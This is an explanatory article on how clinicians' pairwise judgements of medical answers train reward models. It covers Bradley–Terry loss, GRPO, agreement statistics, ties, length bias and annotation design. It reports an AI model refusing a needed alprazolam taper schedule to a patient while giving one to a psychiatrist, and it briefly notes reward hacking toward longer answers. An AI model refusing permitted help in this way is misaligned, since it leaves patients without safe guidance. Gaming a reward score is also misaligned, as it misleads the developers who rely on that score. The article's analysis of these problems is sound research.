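# Clinicians' Pairwise Judgements of Medical Answer Correctness: Cost, Ties, Disagreement and Reward Model Reliability

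## What a clinician's preference label is and how a reward model uses it

Clinicians' pairwise judgements are training data for AI systems that answer medical questions. A clinician reads two answers to the same question and marks one as better. Developers collect thousands of these judgements and use them to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. The scores then guide the training of the system that patients or doctors will use. This general method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn language models into chatbots that follow instructions. It is harder to apply in medicine because clinicians are expensive to hire and often see no difference between two answers or disagree about which is better.

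Suppose a woman asks, "I am 45 and have never had a mammogram. When should I start, and how often should I go?" Answer A tells her to start now and go every two years until she is 74. Answer B tells her to wait for an invitation, which will come when she is between 50 and 53, and then go every three years until she turns 71. The question and its two answers form one preference pair. A clinician reads the answers side by side, without the names of the models that wrote them, and has to say which is more correct.

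Both answers follow official guidance. Answer A matches the *Final Recommendation Statement* of the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), the American expert panel on preventive care, and answer B matches NHS England's *Your guide to NHS breast screening*. The question doesn't mention the woman's country, so a clinician in Ohio would probably choose A and a clinician in Leeds B, and neither would be making a mistake. The guidance also changes over time. In 2016, according to Targeted Oncology's *USPSTF Lowers Age for Recommended Breast Cancer Screening to 40*, the USPSTF recommended routine screening only from 50 and left screening in the forties to individual decision. The USPSTF's *Clinician Summary* excludes people with a high-risk BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene variant, so neither answer is right for this woman if she carries one, and her question doesn't say whether she does.

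A clinician can record only the preferences that the interface allows. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians put their own questions to two randomly chosen models, read both replies and choose one of four options: prefer A, prefer B, tie or prefer neither. They can also type a reason, and did so for 153 of 1,571 judgements. The median judgement took 55 seconds. Some projects also ask how much better the winner is. In *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report on the medical question-answering system of Alibaba's Quark, annotators graded the difference as significant, moderate or slight.

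The standard training method uses only the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, not the clinician's reasons, specialty or country.

### From labels to scores, and from scores to a trained model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last step. Ordinarily a language model ends by predicting the next word. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, who worked on general-purpose answers and not medical ones, describe the usual change: a single linear layer takes the model's internal representation at the end of the answer and converts it into one number. At the start of training that number means nothing. The labels give it a meaning through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

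P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices that clinicians actually made. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

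loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the model scores A 1 point higher than B. If the clinician chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the clinician chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the gap in the other direction, nearly three times as strongly. Over thousands of pairs, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices about as well as the model allows. The loss can also take into account the strength of a preference, if annotators recorded it. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and their model's score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 91.5 to 92.7.

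The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A high score therefore doesn't show that an answer is right, and Xu and colleagues object to preference labels in medicine partly because the labels often fail to reflect absolute correctness. The formula also has no outcome for "equal"; a probability of 50% means that each answer is equally likely to be chosen. It doesn't account for who is choosing, either. If half the clinicians who judge the mammogram pair practise in Ohio and prefer one answer, and the other half practise in Leeds and prefer the other, the loss is lowest when the two answers have the same score, even though every clinician may have had a firm opinion.

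Once trained, the reward model scores answers in place of the clinician. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for an earlier version of the Quark system. The model in training writes eight answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores each one (a separate checker handles rules of style and format). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each score with the rest of the group and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from a reference model. In the team's own comparison, GRPO reached 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.49 for direct preference optimisation, which trained on only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

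Developers want a stand-in for clinicians because training produces more answers than clinicians can practically score. The general-purpose part of Li and colleagues' training data held about 20,000 prompts, so at eight answers each, a single pass produces some 160,000 answers to score. By comparison, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries.

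The substitution also magnifies flaws in the labels. Training pushes the model towards anything that raises the score, whether or not a clinician would approve. Li and colleagues call this "reward hacking" and give longer answers as their example. They had annotators label new outputs during training to keep correcting the reward model. GRPO compares answers within a group, so even if all eight answers are wrong, training makes the highest-scoring one more likely.

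### Why clinicians supply the labels

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without human preferences because a program can compare a final answer with the known one, run code against tests or verify a formal proof. Programs can check some medical answers too. Li and colleagues trained a model on 27,000 exam questions with an exact-match check, and on 16,000 diagnosis tasks where a program compared the model's answer with a standard disease code. Strict rules were too rigid for diagnosis, since one disease can have several names and a diagnosis can be more or less specific. Adding a model-based judge to the rules improved diagnosis by 3 percentage points.

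Open-ended questions have no such answer key. Xu and colleagues point out that correctness can depend on the patient's history, test results and how the illness has developed, and that guidelines change over time and differ between regions and institutions. Elhassan and colleagues add that real clinical questions are often underspecified, as the mammogram question is. Clinicians mostly ask open-ended questions. Only a third of the questions that Wu and colleagues collected resembled the factual recall that medical exams test. Most of the others were about tasks such as choosing a treatment, writing documentation or explaining something to a patient.

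Xu and colleagues built a system to automate this check by breaking an answer into single claims and looking each one up. Its judge, a small model with four billion parameters, recognised 92% of the correct claims but only 35% of the incorrect ones. A larger judge may well do better. But looking up "screening starts at 40" does not settle whether the claim is true for this woman until someone decides which country's guideline applies, and a better search tool cannot recover a fact that the question left out. A clinician cannot recover it either, but can notice that it is missing and prefer the answer that asks for it.

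### Four outcomes that can look alike in a dataset

When a pair does not produce a clear winner, the reason may be any of several quite different things.

| Outcome | What happened | In the mammogram example |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | An annotator compared the answers and found neither significantly better | Both answers advise a scan every two years from 40, in different words |
| Disagreement | Annotators chose different winners | The clinician in Ohio chooses A, the one in Leeds chooses B |
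| Abstention | An annotator gave no judgement | An orthopaedic surgeon skips the pair as outside her field |
| Both wrong | Neither answer is acceptable | The woman carries a BRCA1 variant, and both answers give her an ordinary-risk schedule |

"Both wrong" can overlap with the other outcomes because it rates the answers themselves, not how they compare. Two wrong answers may be equally bad, which makes a tie, or one may be less bad, which makes a decisive pair. One MedArena clinician wrote that two readings of a microscope image were both wrong, but that one was "way off" because it had mistaken brain tissue for liver. If that judgement went into training as a win for the other answer, the Bradley–Terry loss would treat it exactly like a win for a correct answer. Another MedArena comment reads "Essentially a tie, but clearer formatting." Whether the dataset records this as a tie on content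 or a preference on layout depends on the instructions given to clinicians.

Processing can also make disagreement look like a tie. Wang and colleagues had annotators compare answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, to discourage fence-sitting. Annotators could also skip a task or mark both answers as invalid, which left fewer than three usable judgements in under 10% of samples. The team then averaged three judgements per pair and rounded to the nearest whole number, which gave 0 for 22% of the samples. The judgements −1, −1 and +1, for instance, average −0.33 and round to 0, although two of the three annotators preferred the same answer. The team's chart of the data labels these pairs "as good as", but the 22% measures disagreement, because the average could round to 0 only if annotators disagreed about which answer was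 better.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. Suppose two clinicians judge the same 100 pairs and each must choose A or B:

| | Second clinician chooses A | Second clinician chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician chooses A | 40 | 10 |
| First clinician chooses B | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 pairs, so raw agreement is 80%. But each of them chooses A half the time, and two people who tossed coins would agree on half the pairs as well. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

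kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Now suppose that answer A usually comes from a stronger model. Both clinicians choose A on 75 pairs, both choose B on 5, and they split on the remaining 20. Raw agreement is still 80%, but each clinician chooses A 85% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.745, and kappa falls to 0.22. Because kappa can vary widely at the same raw agreement, it is hard to interpret without knowing how often annotators used each option.

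In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians independently judged each of 7,034 medical preference pairs. They were unanimous on 55.2% and split two to one on the rest. If they had chosen at random between two options, they would have been unanimous on about 25%. Two physicians picked at random would agree on about 70% of pairs, because they would agree on all of the unanimous ones and, on average, a third of the others. The published kappa is 0.47, which is usually described as moderate. With two options used equally often, 70% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.40, so the published value implies a chance agreement rate somewhat below one half, as could happen if the physicians had more than two options. The label was the majority vote, so on nearly 45% of the pairs one of the three physicians had not chosen the recorded winner.

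Weighted kappa measures agreement on graded scales and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Wang and colleagues used the quadratic version, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Their kappa was 0.489 on the raw judgements. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar judgements per pair and dropped the pairs that still varied widely, and to 0.878 after they also removed the pairs whose judgements averaged zero. The annotators did not revise their judgements, so the increase came from the filtering. A high kappa in a published dataset may therefore reflect the filtering more than the difficulty of the judgements. Kappa also can't be used to distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one who disagrees with the others. Elhassan and colleagues warn that disagreement between clinicians can reflect real ambiguity or different assumptions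 about risk and context, as well as noise.

Xu and colleagues report that correctness labels take costly expert time and that the experts found no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs. Conventional Bradley–Terry training discards these ties, though the Quark team added a term to the loss to use them. If half the pairs are tied and three clinicians judge each pair, a developer who discards the ties pays for six expert judgements per decisive pair. If those clinicians split as often as Lyu and colleagues' physicians did, many of the decisive pairs would have a two-to-one vote.

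## Asking which answer is more correct, not which is better liked

Clinicians who see no difference in correctness between two answers may still prefer one, perhaps because it is clearer or more detailed. Asking "Which do you prefer?" instead of "Which is more correct?" therefore turns some ties into wins, which makes the dataset look more informative. But the reward model's training data then doesn't distinguish wins for correctness from wins for clarity or detail, and the developer can't separate them later unless the clinicians also recorded their reasons. The developer therefore has to choose the criterion before collecting any labels.

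Published studies sometimes blur correctness and preference. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Blankson, 2026), 52 physicians ranked replies by GPT-4, Meta AI and verified doctors on Reddit to patients' questions. The paper describes this as a ranking by accuracy and responsiveness, but the instructions asked physicians to rank the replies from most to least preferred, by which one "most appropriately answers the question", and added, "There is no right or wrong order." GPT-4's replies ranked above the doctors' in 118 of 150 comparisons. This clearly shows which replies these physicians preferred, but it is weak evidence about accuracy because nobody told them to rank inaccurate replies lower.

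### Preferences and safety scores from the same clinicians

Asking the same clinicians both questions about the same answers gives a stricter comparison. Elhassan and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, did this with MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians judge medical answers from language models. They collected 26,804 blind comparisons covering 13 models and 9,236 questions from 76 specialties. The clinicians chose the better answer and also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy (factual correctness and agreement with current guidelines) and harmlessness (the absence of dangerous recommendations). A score of −1 marked a notable problem and −2 a dangerous or seriously misleading answer. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, an earlier paper by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, reported the same pattern from 18,685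 comparisons on the platform, so the two papers are best read as one study.

The authors define two rates for each criterion. The contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the clinician gave the chosen answer a lower score than the rejected one. The non-informativeness rate is the share in which the chosen answer scored no higher, so it includes the contradictions and all the pairs with equal scores. Subtracting one rate from the other separates the possible outcomes:

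| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower (contradiction) | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored higher | Non-informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% | 39.0% |
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% | 45.3% |

The chosen answer had no advantage on any of these criteria in 19.8% of comparisons. These figures come from the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, which are about a fifth of the total.

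Elhassan and colleagues then tested which features of an answer predict the clinician's choice. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each group of features and measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect prediction. Scores for accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551. What they call surface features, which are length and clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, reached 0.588. Behavioural features, which are signs that the model had refused to answer or had referred the patient onward, reached 0.0002. All the features together reached 0.731. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety.

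### How far the MOOVE figures support that conclusion

The non-informativeness rates overstate the problem because they include pairs in which the clinician gave both answers the same accuracy score, so neither choice could favour the more accurate one. When the accuracy scores differed, clinicians on MOOVE chose the answer they had scored higher in about 97% of pairs (61.0 out of 63.1). For harmlessness, the figure is 93%. These percentages may be somewhat too high, since the same person made both judgements and may have scored a favourite generously.

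The equal scores are the larger problem for someone building a training set. If the MOOVE preferences were used to train a reward model meant to measure accuracy, the preferred answer in 39% of the pairs would be one that the clinician had not rated more accurate. Some of those answers may have had an advantage too small to show on a five-point scale, and others won for different reasons. If the clinicians had been asked which answer was more correct, they would presumably have recorded many of these pairs as ties, like those the Quark team's experts recorded.

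The comparison between safety and surface features is also less decisive than it looks. The separate fits, 0.551 for safety and 0.588 for surface features, add up to more than 1, so the features must overlap heavily. Adding the safety scores to the surface features raises the fit by about 0.14, and adding the surface features to the safety scores raises it by about 0.18. Clinicians tend to rate the same answers as accurate, clear and complete, so the regressions can't show which of these qualities influenced them. It is also odd to class completeness as a surface feature in medicine, since an answer about chest pain that leaves out when to call an ambulance could put a patient at risk. Moving completeness to the safety group could easily reverse the order of the two fits.

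The claim in the title of *Preferred, Not Safer* rests largely on a comparison between models, where the evidence is weakest. Elhassan and colleagues rank the models with a Bradley–Terry score fitted to the preferences, and compare this ranking with each model's failure rate, the share of its scores at −1 or below. Each preference compares two answers to the same question, but the failure rates are averaged over different questions for different models. Clinicians tested only five of the listed models on electrocardiogram images, a specialty in which 87% of answers failed on accuracy. Those five have overall accuracy failure rates between 26% and 42%, while none of the other seven exceeds 19%. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of questions is uneven and warn against treating the table as a contest between models, but the uneven mix also undermines any comparison of the preference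 ranking with failure rates.

The paper's scatter plot gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. The results table lists 12 models, not 13, and across those 12 the correlation between preference score and failure rate works out at about −0.06. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5, so the data don't show whether clinicians tend to prefer the safer models or the more harmful ones. The paper's main example is also weak evidence. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, against 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper describes as more conservative. But Gemini 2.5 Flash came second in the preference ranking, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

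The proposed remedy is to flip a preference label whenever the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for accuracy or harmlessness, and then refit the Bradley–Terry model. The new ranking is bound to agree better with the rubric scores, because those scores determine which labels are flipped. Only an outside measure, such as a second panel's judgements, could show that the adjusted ranking is safer. The remedy also affects few pairs, since contradictions on the two criteria make up at most about 6% of comparisons, and it does nothing about the much larger group with equal scores.

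### What clinicians say they liked, and what they chose

MedArena asked the 357 clinicians who had used it by November 2025 which model they preferred, without giving them a criterion. Clinicians typed 153 reasons for their preferences, which Wu and colleagues sorted into categories using a language model. About a third concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy and clinical validity, and about a tenth references and up-to-date guidelines. The share for depth and detail rose to 75% when clinicians wanted help with documentation, while presentation accounted for 60% of reasons when they wanted something to tell a patient.

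A fifth of 153 comments is only about 30, all from clinicians who chose to write one. The categories also overlap. For example, the references category includes a complaint that a model had cited a nonexistent source and a remark that a 2024 guideline had changed the threshold for giving bicarbonate. Both are about whether the answer is true. Comments about detail can be clinical too, as when one clinician preferred an answer because its instructions covered patients with psoriasis. Accuracy probably matters more to these clinicians than the published share suggests. But even if every comment about references were counted under accuracy, the two categories together would make up only about 30% of the comments.

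The choices themselves reveal a preference for longer answers. The median preferred answer had 4,386 characters and the median rejected one 3,804. To find out whether length itself was responsible, Wu and colleagues added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)))

In this version s is the overall strength of the model that wrote the answer. Each d is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, and each w is the weight that the fitted model gives to that feature. The researchers standardised the differences, so the weights are comparable. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is ahead by one standard deviation would win this often:

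| Style feature | Weight | Chance of winning | 95% interval for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.63 | 65% | 57% to 73% |
| Lists | −0.40 | 40% | 32% to 49% |
| Length | 0.12 | 53% | 48% to 58% |
| Citations | 0.11 | 53% | 48% to 58% |
| Headers | 0.09 | 52% | 49% to 55% |

Bold text helped, lists hurt slightly, and the effect of length was no longer distinguishable from zero. The adjustment hardly changed the models' overall ranking (the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.96), though the leading model fell to third. Wu and colleagues conclude that length has little effect on how clinicians perceive quality once other factors are controlled for.

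That may be good enough for a leaderboard, but it should not reassure anyone training a reward model. The adjusted formula gives every model its own strength score, so if a model usually writes long answers, its score absorbs part of any preference for length. A reward model has no such term. It compares two texts without information about which model wrote them, and in the raw data the longer text tends to win. It can also learn the preference for bold text, which remained after the adjustment and has nothing to do with medicine.

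Clinicians in MOOVE also tended to choose the longer answer. Elhassan and colleagues report that long answers failed on harmlessness 50% of the time and short ones 23%, but these figures are not a safe basis for saying that longer answers are more dangerous. No model in their results table has a harmlessness failure rate above 18%, so the figures by length must rest on different ratings or a different definition.

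### Length under a correctness question

Length still affects annotators' judgements when they are asked about correctness, but in a different way. Xu and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the Quark annotators favoured concise answers when judging correctness and wordy ones when judging completeness. This makes sense because each additional sentence may introduce an error or cover a point that matters.

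Putting both kinds of label into one dataset can teach a reward model to favour long answers even when judging correctness. Suppose that the shorter answer wins 55% of the correctness pairs and the longer answer wins 75% of the completeness pairs. In an equal mixture, the longer answer wins 60% of the time. Because the data don't show which question produced each label, the reward model can reduce its loss by giving long answers higher scores. It will then do the same on correctness pairs, where the longer answer won only 45% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that their reward models developed this "longer-is-better" rule, so they sampled the training pairs from length groups to make length less useful as a shortcut. Separate reward models for correctness and usefulness, which the Quark system also has, avoid mixing the labels.

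Another group, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), found contrary evidence on correctness in *CQA-Eval*. They hired six physicians to rate answers to 100 real patient questions. Doctors had written a third of the answers, GPT-4 a third and Llama 3.1 a third. Correctness meant that an answer "aligns with current medical knowledge". Three physicians rated each answer, both as a whole and sentence by sentence.

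| Author of the answer | Average length (tokens) | Correctness, whole answer | Correctness, single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The doctors' short answers scored lowest when physicians judged whole answers and highest when they judged single sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for information or liked the models' style of presentation. But a physician who reads a whole answer can also mark it down for what it leaves out, whereas a single sentence isn't wrong because the answer omits something else. Some of the 0.21 difference may therefore be a penalty for omissions that raters included in their correctness scores. The scores alone can't separate the two explanations, and a developer whose question doesn't say how to treat omissions will have the same problem.

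Clinicians don't always want more text, either. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors given model-written drafts of replies to patients often tried to shorten them, although in the condition where they edited the text directly, they left 110 of 144 drafts unchanged. One MedArena clinician called an answer "a bit unwieldy" and asked for a brief one. The preferred length depends on the answer's reader and purpose, which is another reason to keep length preferences from accidentally affecting a correctness score.

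### The case for asking about overall preference

Patients need more than a correct answer. They act on what they understand, so a true but confusing answer can still do harm. When Wu and colleagues first presented MedArena in April 2025, they argued that evaluation should go beyond correctness, because clinicians often choose an answer for its detail and clarity, which automated measures miss. An overall preference also lets clinicians weigh everything at once, as a doctor would when choosing a leaflet for a patient.

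Omissions are the strongest part of this argument. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 cases from physicians' real requests for specialist advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. Depending on the AI system, following its recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. A clinician who checked the recommendations only for false or harmful advice would have missed most of the severe errors.

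*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who takes 6 mg a day of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. The patient has ten days of pills left, a six-week wait for a new psychiatrist and a family doctor who won't prescribe the drug. When the patient asked how to taper the dose, Claude Opus refused to give a schedule in all five graded replies, though it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to find a prescriber. It gave a schedule every time when a psychiatrist presented the same case. If clinicians are asked to count only false statements, a careful refusal can beat a schedule with one mistake, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn to reward refusals.

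Gringras wrote the benchmark's 60 scenarios to set caution against helpfulness, so they don't show how common such refusals are. The scores depend heavily on how an omission is defined. Gringras had two AI judges score the replies for harmful omissions under differently worded instructions. The second judge found no harmful omission in 87% of the replies in which the first judge found one. Two physicians who used the second judge's rubric agreed with that judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras therefore attributes the gap between the judges to that rubric, which limits the penalty for any refusal that points the patient to usable help.

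Overall preference still isn't a good label for training. It reflects an omission only if the clinician notices it and lets it outweigh layout, tone and everything else, and the label doesn't record whether that happened. It is better to ask about each important criterion separately. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) prompts an AI judge for separate verdicts on completeness, relevance and concision. Human experts cost more than an AI judge, so a developer will usually have to settle for asking them one or two questions.

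### Wording the question

For a dataset about correctness, the main question could read:

> Which answer is more medically correct for the person asking? Assume the person lives in [country], and use the guidelines in force on [date]. Weigh each error by the harm it could do if the person acted on it. Count an omission as an error only if it could lead to serious harm. If the right advice depends on a fact that the question doesn't give, treat an answer that says so as more correct than one that guesses. Ignore length, layout, tone and any extra detail that doesn't change the advice.

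Each sentence settles a question that clinicians would otherwise answer differently. Naming the country removes the conflict between Ohio and Leeds over the mammogram question, but the resulting reward model is reliable only for that country. A developer covering several countries could put the country into the question itself, so that the reward model receives it too. Weighing errors by harm means that one wrong dose outweighs three outdated statistics, whereas counting errors would give the opposite result. Under the sentence about missing facts, an answer that asks whether the woman carries a BRCA variant gets credit. Without that sentence, some clinicians would mark the answer down as evasive.

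The question also assumes that clinicians will find the errors, which is optimistic. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers checked chatbot answers section by section. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which an annotator or an AI judge had flagged as possibly wrong. In 70% of the comparisons between a first annotator and an expert, the annotator had passed a section in which the expert found an error. This is not the miss rate for ordinary text, because most of the reviewed sections had been flagged. The experts also disagreed with each other on 19% of the sections that two of them reviewed. Still, the result is a good reason to have clinicians highlight every statement they think is wrong before they choose the more correct answer. In Bologna and colleagues' study, judging sentence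 by sentence also raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9 on a version of kappa, though it took nearly twice as long.

The hardest choice is how to treat omissions. Answer A on mammograms, for example, follows the American guidance. A hypothetical answer C gives the same advice and adds that women with a BRCA variant need a different schedule. For an American woman at ordinary risk, every statement in both answers is true.

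| Rule for omissions | Likely label | What training then rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Only false statements count | Tie | Saying little, since an answer that commits to nothing can't be wrong |
| Omissions count if they could cause serious harm | C is more correct | Including important warnings, as far as clinicians agree on which ones are important |
| Anything missing counts | C is more correct | Adding true detail of any kind, and so length |

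The sample wording uses the middle rule because the other two have predictable side effects. Its weakness is that counting omissions in the main question brings some of the disagreement about them into the correctness label. When Bologna and colleagues asked physicians whether an answer communicated the relevant risks, agreement reached only 0.24 to 0.43, far below the figures for correctness, probably because each physician had to imagine what the answer should have said.

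A developer who has room for a second question should therefore take omissions out of the first and ask separately: "Does either answer leave out something that could lead to serious harm? If so, what?" The Quark annotation scheme similarly puts missing medical warnings under harmlessness and other missing content under completeness. A senior clinician can later check an omission named in the written reply against a guideline, which is not possible with a vote for A or B alone.

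## Setting up the comparison: annotators, answer options and instructions

Besides wording the question, a developer has to decide who judges the answers, what the judges see and which options they have. A breast surgeon and a pathologist may label the same two answers about mammograms differently because only one of them uses the screening guidelines every week. Either might choose answer A if the form offers only A and B, but "tie" if that is also an option.

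### Choosing questions and producing two answers

Real users' questions resemble those a deployed system will face, but they need cleaning. Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, built an early open dataset of doctors' comparisons from 4,271 inputs to Lavita AI's medical chatbot. They removed duplicates and non-English text, used GPT-4 to discard inputs without a medical question, checked its selections by hand and kept one question from each cluster of similar ones. That left 1,077 questions. GPT-4 and the human checkers tended to disagree about inputs such as "What dose of spermidine did they use?", which nobody can answer without the earlier conversation.

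Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, excluded follow-up questions. They sampled 100 questions in each of 36 specialties from one week of OpenEvidence use. OpenEvidence is an AI tool for doctors. An AI model then lightly rewrote the questions to remove identifying details. This protects patients, but a rewrite that drops someone's age or country can also remove the fact needed to choose between two answers.

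Some developers use newly written cases instead. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, had physicians write 500 cases so that no model could have been trained on them, and had at least two other physicians review each one. Novelty matters most for a test set, while for training data it is more important that the questions resemble those users will ask.

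The two answers can come from different models or from one model run twice, and this choice affects the tie rate. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and found more ties between closely matched models. A developer could get fewer ties by pairing a strong model with a weak one. But during GRPO the reward model has to rank several answers from the same model, and training it on easy comparisons may not prepare it for that.

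Length limits also affect the comparison. Hosseini and colleagues asked the models for at most three sentences, although their paper's title includes the term "long-form", so their results may not apply to full-page answers. Bologna and colleagues set a limit of 270 words and had to drop four answers that broke off mid-sentence.

### Recruiting, matching and training clinicians

Feng and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to recruit specialists. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 US physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. The team matched questions to each physician's specialty, as listed in the national registry. The weak point is that OpenEvidence ran the survey and its own product was one of the four systems compared. To check for bias, the team recruited similar numbers of users and non-users of the product. Both groups rated its answers above the other systems', though non-users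 generally did so by a smaller margin.

Bologna and colleagues found their six physicians through Upwork, a freelance platform, and acknowledge that some credentials could be outdated, overstated or false. They also ran two pilot studies in which candidates had to explain any large disagreement with the others. Pilots like these are a useful addition to a licence check, because someone with a valid licence may still read long answers carelessly.

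Checks should continue once the work starts. Feng and colleagues excluded 18 ratings that physicians submitted in under ten seconds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of general users' preferences, discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete answers and other irregularities. In medicine, a test pair needs an undisputed winner, for example because the other answer contains a tenfold dosing error. Otherwise, the developer will dismiss competent clinicians for disagreeing.

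The CLEVER study didn't match annotators to topics by specialty. A professor of pathophysiology, a neurologist and a haematologist-oncologist all judged every topic. They gave many "neutral" votes in specialised areas, which Kocaman and colleagues attributed to gaps in the panel's expertise, so some of those apparent ties were probably abstentions. Ties can still be common with matching. When Feng and colleagues' physicians compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, they favoured Gemini in 28.5% of cases and Claude in 26.4%, and rated the two equal in the remaining 45% or so.

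A separate "I can't judge this" button keeps abstentions out of the tie count. In *MedSonor* (2026), a study of a medical model that processes audio, six physicians marked 12 of 720 comparisons as unjudgeable, and the researchers excluded these instead of counting them as ties.

Clinicians then need training on the instructions. Hosseini and colleagues showed their draft criteria to three doctors, ran a trial round and kept the trial questions out of the final data. The doctors suggested merging "unnecessary additional content" and "missing important content" into one criterion, "efficiency". The merged criterion gives doctors no guidance on choosing between an answer with unnecessary content and one that leaves out important content. In the last of the four batches, two doctors agreed on efficiency for only 11% of pairs, the rate expected by chance. A trial round should therefore measure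 agreement as well as check whether the instructions seem clear.

### Hiding the models and randomising the order

Clinicians who know which company's model wrote an answer may let their opinion of the company affect their judgement. John Snow Labs, the company behind CLEVER, was comparing two of its own models with GPT-4o, so it had particular reason to keep the raters blind. Kocaman and colleagues removed the model names, shuffled the answers for every question and trained the raters to recognise bias. The company's models were not publicly available, so the raters could not have learned their style beforehand.

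The blinding was still imperfect. The paper describes the raters as employees in one place and as external contractors in another, and says they had worked with the company before. Shuffling hid the models' names, but John Snow Labs had trained its models to be brief, so a rater who noticed a run of short answers could have guessed that they came from the same source.

Other studies tried to remove such clues. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* put all answers into the same font and layout, and none of its three raters reported recognising a model. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, which compared AI models with cardiologists, a cardiologist edited the models' answers to match the doctors' style, and the researchers told the 30 raters that all the answers came from trainee doctors. Restyling suits studies comparing systems but causes a problem in training data. If clinicians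 judge an edited answer and the reward model trains on the original, the label may not fit the text, so the dataset should contain exactly what the clinicians saw.

Citations are harder to handle because they can reveal which system wrote an answer but also help a clinician check a claim. Feng and colleagues randomly assigned two-thirds of their physicians to see answers without citations. These physicians still had to say which answer had the more authoritative sources, and OpenEvidence had its largest lead on that question. Some answers named guidelines in the text, which gave the physicians some basis for judging, but they could also have favored the answer they liked better overall. It is safer not to ask annotators about anything the display hides.

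The order of the answers also affects judgements. Wang and colleagues found that annotators leaned towards the second answer, most strongly when they rated the winner only "slightly better". In Hosseini and colleagues' study, two AI judges changed their verdict in 17% of cases when the answers swapped places. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one model, but it doesn't correct the individual labels, so the systematic error becomes random noise in the reward model's training data. Developers can measure the effect if they record each answer's position, and they can also show some pairs again in reverse order.

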